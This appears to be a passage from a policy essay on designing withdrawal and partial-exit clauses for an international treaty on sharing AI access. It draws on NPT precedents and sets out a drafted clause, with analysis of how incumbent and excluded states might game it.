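Under a partial exit clause, a state that had waited too long for AI access could withdraw its payments, trade preferences and recognition of the incumbents' status while keeping its safety duties. The treaty would have to allow this expressly, because the general law of treaties normally lets a state withdraw only from a whole treaty. Iran has done almost the reverse under the NPT by remaining a member while keeping out most of the inspectors.

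No close precedent exists, but some treaties hold a departing state to particular duties. Companies in a state that left the 1971 oil fund still owed contributions for spills before it left. Finke points out that the treaty banning nuclear weapons still binds a state at war until the war ends, even if the state's twelve months' notice has run out.

Partial exit would let a group act without alarming its neighbours, and other governments would have little reason to punish it. But if the governments that leave keep obeying the limits, incumbents may not care whether those governments recognise anyone's status. Pretorius and Sauer's plan for leaving the NPT has the same weakness. A government that only wanted to save money could also use a delayed model as an excuse to stop paying while still benefiting from the security the agreement provided.

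Recognition would matter more if the treaty set each incumbent's limit on training runs in proportion to the share of excluded states that still recognised its status. If ten of thirty excluded states made a partial exit, the limit would fall by a third. The incumbent would lose some of what it gained by delaying, and the lower limit would reduce the amount of dangerous AI in the world.

### Proposals to make leaving harder

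Most published proposals on withdrawal target the departing state and would not penalize an incumbent that broke its promise. The best developed come from Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's inspections when North Korea left the NPT. In *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal*, Goldschmidt (2020) accepts that nobody can deny a state its right to leave and wants to discourage withdrawal in advance.

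In *Securing Irreversible IAEA Safeguards to Close the Next NPT Loophole*, Goldschmidt (2015) argued that the main gap is that a state's ordinary inspection agreement ends when it leaves the NPT. He proposed using an older kind of agreement, covering particular plants, that would take effect only if the ordinary one ended. A state could get out of it only by giving up the supplied items or after they had become unusable. To build a bomb after leaving the NPT, it would have to either break a binding agreement, which would give the Security Council grounds to act, or spend time building new plants.

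Goldschmidt insists that suppliers should require a country to sign an inspection agreement before they ship anything, because he thinks it unrealistic to expect a country that is expelling inspectors to sign a new agreement with them. Before shipping AI chips, an incumbent could likewise require the recipient to sign a lasting inspection agreement for the data centre that will house them.

Other proposals would make a departing state return what it had received. The European Union argued, in a working paper for the NPT Review Conference (2005), that a state leaving the treaty should stop using nuclear technology acquired from other countries. In 2009, Security Council Resolution 1887 urged suppliers to keep a right to demand the return of nuclear goods, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit*. But the resolution is not binding, and the European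 Society of International Law's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* argues that no general duty of return exists, because the law of treaties protects rights that a state acquired while it was a member. A supplier that wants its goods back therefore needs to write that into the deal.

For AI, the value of such a clause depends on what the supplier provided. The supplier can switch off a hosted model and ask for the return of chips, which are valuable and easy to count. It cannot be sure of recovering model weights, because the state may have kept a copy, and it cannot take back what engineers have learned.

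Resolution 1887 also promised that the Security Council would deal with any withdrawal from the NPT "without delay", but getting the Council to agree is difficult. The Acronym Institute points out that in 1993 the Council could have ordered North Korea to stay in the treaty until the dispute over inspections was settled, but China would not support action to restrain North Korea. To get around this, Goldschmidt urged the Council in 2020 to pass a binding resolution that applies to every country, before anyone knows which country it will be used against. Ford observes that the failure to act has not come from "a lack of ideas".

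Goldschmidt's resolution would give inspectors wider rights once they had found a state in breach of its obligations. An excluded state with a clean record would not trigger it by complaining that its model was late. The barriers that Scher and colleagues propose for AI would apply even to that state. During its year of notice, it would have to move its large chip clusters and any advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, to holders the executive council approves, or permanently disable them.

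Scher and colleagues mention stronger methods that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could fit clusters with switches that let either of them permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could stop working without regular approval from several governments, or countries could place important data centres in third countries that could seize them if the owner withdrew.

### What harder exit prevents and what it costs

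Scher and colleagues want these barriers because one country's race to superintelligence could lead others to follow. Lasting inspections would do the most to prevent that. In the earlier example of five forbidden projects, the risk that at least one would succeed was about 23%. If inspectors stayed in those countries and raised the chance of stopping each project from 95% to 98%, the risk would fall to about 10%. Fewer states would probably start a project, because they would know inspectors were watching.

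But an excluded state that must surrender its chips before leaving has very little leverage. The draft gives it few other remedies. A dispute that two states cannot settle goes to the executive council, whose first members are the United States and China. Only the council votes on amendments, and it need not adopt those that other members suggest. The draft does not promise members access to models they did not train, and each model's owner decides whether to grant it.

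In the game that Daßler and colleagues use, the more a weak state would lose by quitting, the worse powerful members can treat it. If exit barriers raised that loss from 4 points to 20, powerful members could leave the state 20 points worse off than if it had never joined. A cautious government would foresee this and refuse to sign, so the agreement would have fewer members and inspectors could not visit that state.

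The danger of easy exit may also be smaller than it looks. In their essay on legal safeguards, Daßler and colleagues report that exit clauses do not make withdrawal more likely. In their model, the clause works because powerful members restrain themselves to keep the others from leaving, so nobody needs to use it. But few organisations have had to contain a technology as dangerous as advanced AI, and past withdrawals may be a poor guide to how states would behave when leaving could bring a military advantage.

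Exit clauses can keep much of the safety benefit with less of the unfairness. Lasting inspections prevent secret projects without taking anything from a state that has none, whereas surrendering chips also punishes a state that only wants to run permitted models. Incumbents could accept the same inspections. Goldschmidt recommends something similar for nuclear plants, because states are less likely to respect a rule that looks like a double standard. Daßler and colleagues suggest special exit penalties for powerful members, which in an AI agreement would apply to the countries whose departure would do the most damage.

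The multi-government approval for chips could also be used to penalize an incumbent that delays access. If excluded states jointly held one of the approvals, they could refuse to renew it for the incumbent's largest training clusters. This would hurt the incumbent far more than losing payments and would not make anyone less safe, at least if hospitals and banks did not depend on the same chips. However, it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing agreeing to this arrangement.

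### A drafted example

A more modest clause could combine a dated promise, a collective trigger and partial exit. In plain language, it might read:

1. By 31 December 2029, each incumbent shall give every excluded state hosted access to a model no more than a year older than the incumbent's best, with the monthly chip-hours listed in the annex.
2. If an incumbent is 12 months late, any state still waiting may ask the Access Panel for a finding. The Panel shall decide within two months whether the incumbent is late and whether it has an excuse listed in the annex.
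3. If the Panel finds an unexcused delay, excluded states have three months to lodge notices. The Panel shall keep the notices sealed until it holds them from a third of the excluded states. If it does not receive that many, they lapse.
4. Once a third have lodged notices, all parties shall hold a conference lasting up to six months. No notice takes effect during the conference. If the Panel confirms that access has arrived, the notices lapse.
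5. If access has not arrived when the conference ends, each state that lodged a notice may stop its payments and trade preferences to the late incumbent and withdraw recognition of its status. Limits on chips, training and research, and all inspections, continue to apply to that state.
6. A state that has made a partial exit shall resume these duties within 30 days of receiving access.

Excluded states and incumbents would each appoint half of the Panel's members, who would then choose a chair whom neither side employs. The Panel would also need its own testers, because many governments could not tell whether they had received the model they were promised.

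The timetable favors incumbents. The steps take 12, two, three and six months, so partial exit begins 23 months after the missed date. Suppose the late incumbent gains 3 a month from delay, and each excluded state's payments and preferences are worth 0.2 a month to it. The incumbent could gain 69 by stalling for 23 months and delivering on the last day of the conference. If ten of thirty states then partially withdrew, it would lose only 2 a month and still gain from further delay. At least 16 would have to leave to make delivery the better choice.

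A seventh paragraph could fix much of this by requiring a refund of all thirty states' payments and preferences for every late month, starting with the first. Each month of delay would then earn the incumbent 3, but would cost it 6 if the Panel ruled against it. The incumbent would still expect to gain by waiting if it thought the chance of such a ruling was below 50%.

### How incumbents would try to get round it

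The incumbent would therefore target the Panel first. It could delay the choice of chair, or use security as an excuse and refuse to show the evidence because it was secret. If the two sides could not agree on a chair within a month, an outside official could appoint one. The annex should let an incumbent withhold a model only from the country where the security problem arose, and only for a fixed time.

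It could also deliver a slow, heavily restricted service in the eleventh month, withdraw it in the thirteenth and claim that the count of late months had restarted. The treaty should add up all late months, even if they aren't consecutive. The phrase "the incumbent's best" leaves another loophole, since a company can call its strongest system an unfinished prototype and keep it for internal use. The drafters could define the phrase to cover any model that the company's staff had used for more than three months.

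Sealed notices would make side deals harder than usual, because the incumbent would not know which states to approach. But the incumbent could still give real access to 21 of the thirty states and leave the other nine waiting, too few to supply the ten notices the clause requires. Setting the threshold at a third of the states still waiting would solve this, since three of the nine could then force a conference, though three small countries could not do much damage by withdrawing if the conference failed.

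An incumbent could also recruit friendly new members, as the United States did before the vote on the NPT. If fifteen tiny states joined, a third of the excluded states would rise from ten to fifteen. The treaty could prevent this by counting only states that had joined at least two years before the missed date.

### How excluded states would try to use it

Some governments would prefer a missed deadline to a working model because they could then demand a refund. A state short of money could fail to prepare a secure connection for the hosted service and wait for the date to pass. North Korea caused part of the delay to its own reactors, and the two sides argued for years about who was responsible. The Panel would have to decide whose fault a delay was, and the annex should list what each recipient must have ready and by when.

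If a state still had no model a year after a partial exit, it might start looking for more leverage. It could delay inspectors' visas or lose chip records, obstructions too small to count as an open breach. The treaty could provide that any refusal of inspection cancels the partial exit and suspends the state's claim to access. Inspectors would then need to report small obstructions promptly, even when they sympathised with the state.

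Rival incumbents would also have reasons to interfere. If the United States were late and China had delivered on time, China could encourage states to file notices against the United States and offer to replace the lost trade. This would help excluded states as long as the two countries competed to serve them. If both countries were late, each could wait for the other to deliver first, so the Panel should rule on both at once and let states stop their payments to both.

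A state whose partial exit had failed could still leave the whole treaty under the ordinary withdrawal clause. Removing that right would make the treaty safer in theory, but many governments would probably refuse to sign it. The drafters could instead require every member to accept a lasting inspection agreement when it joined. A state that left the whole treaty could then stop obeying the limits, but inspectors could still see what it was building.
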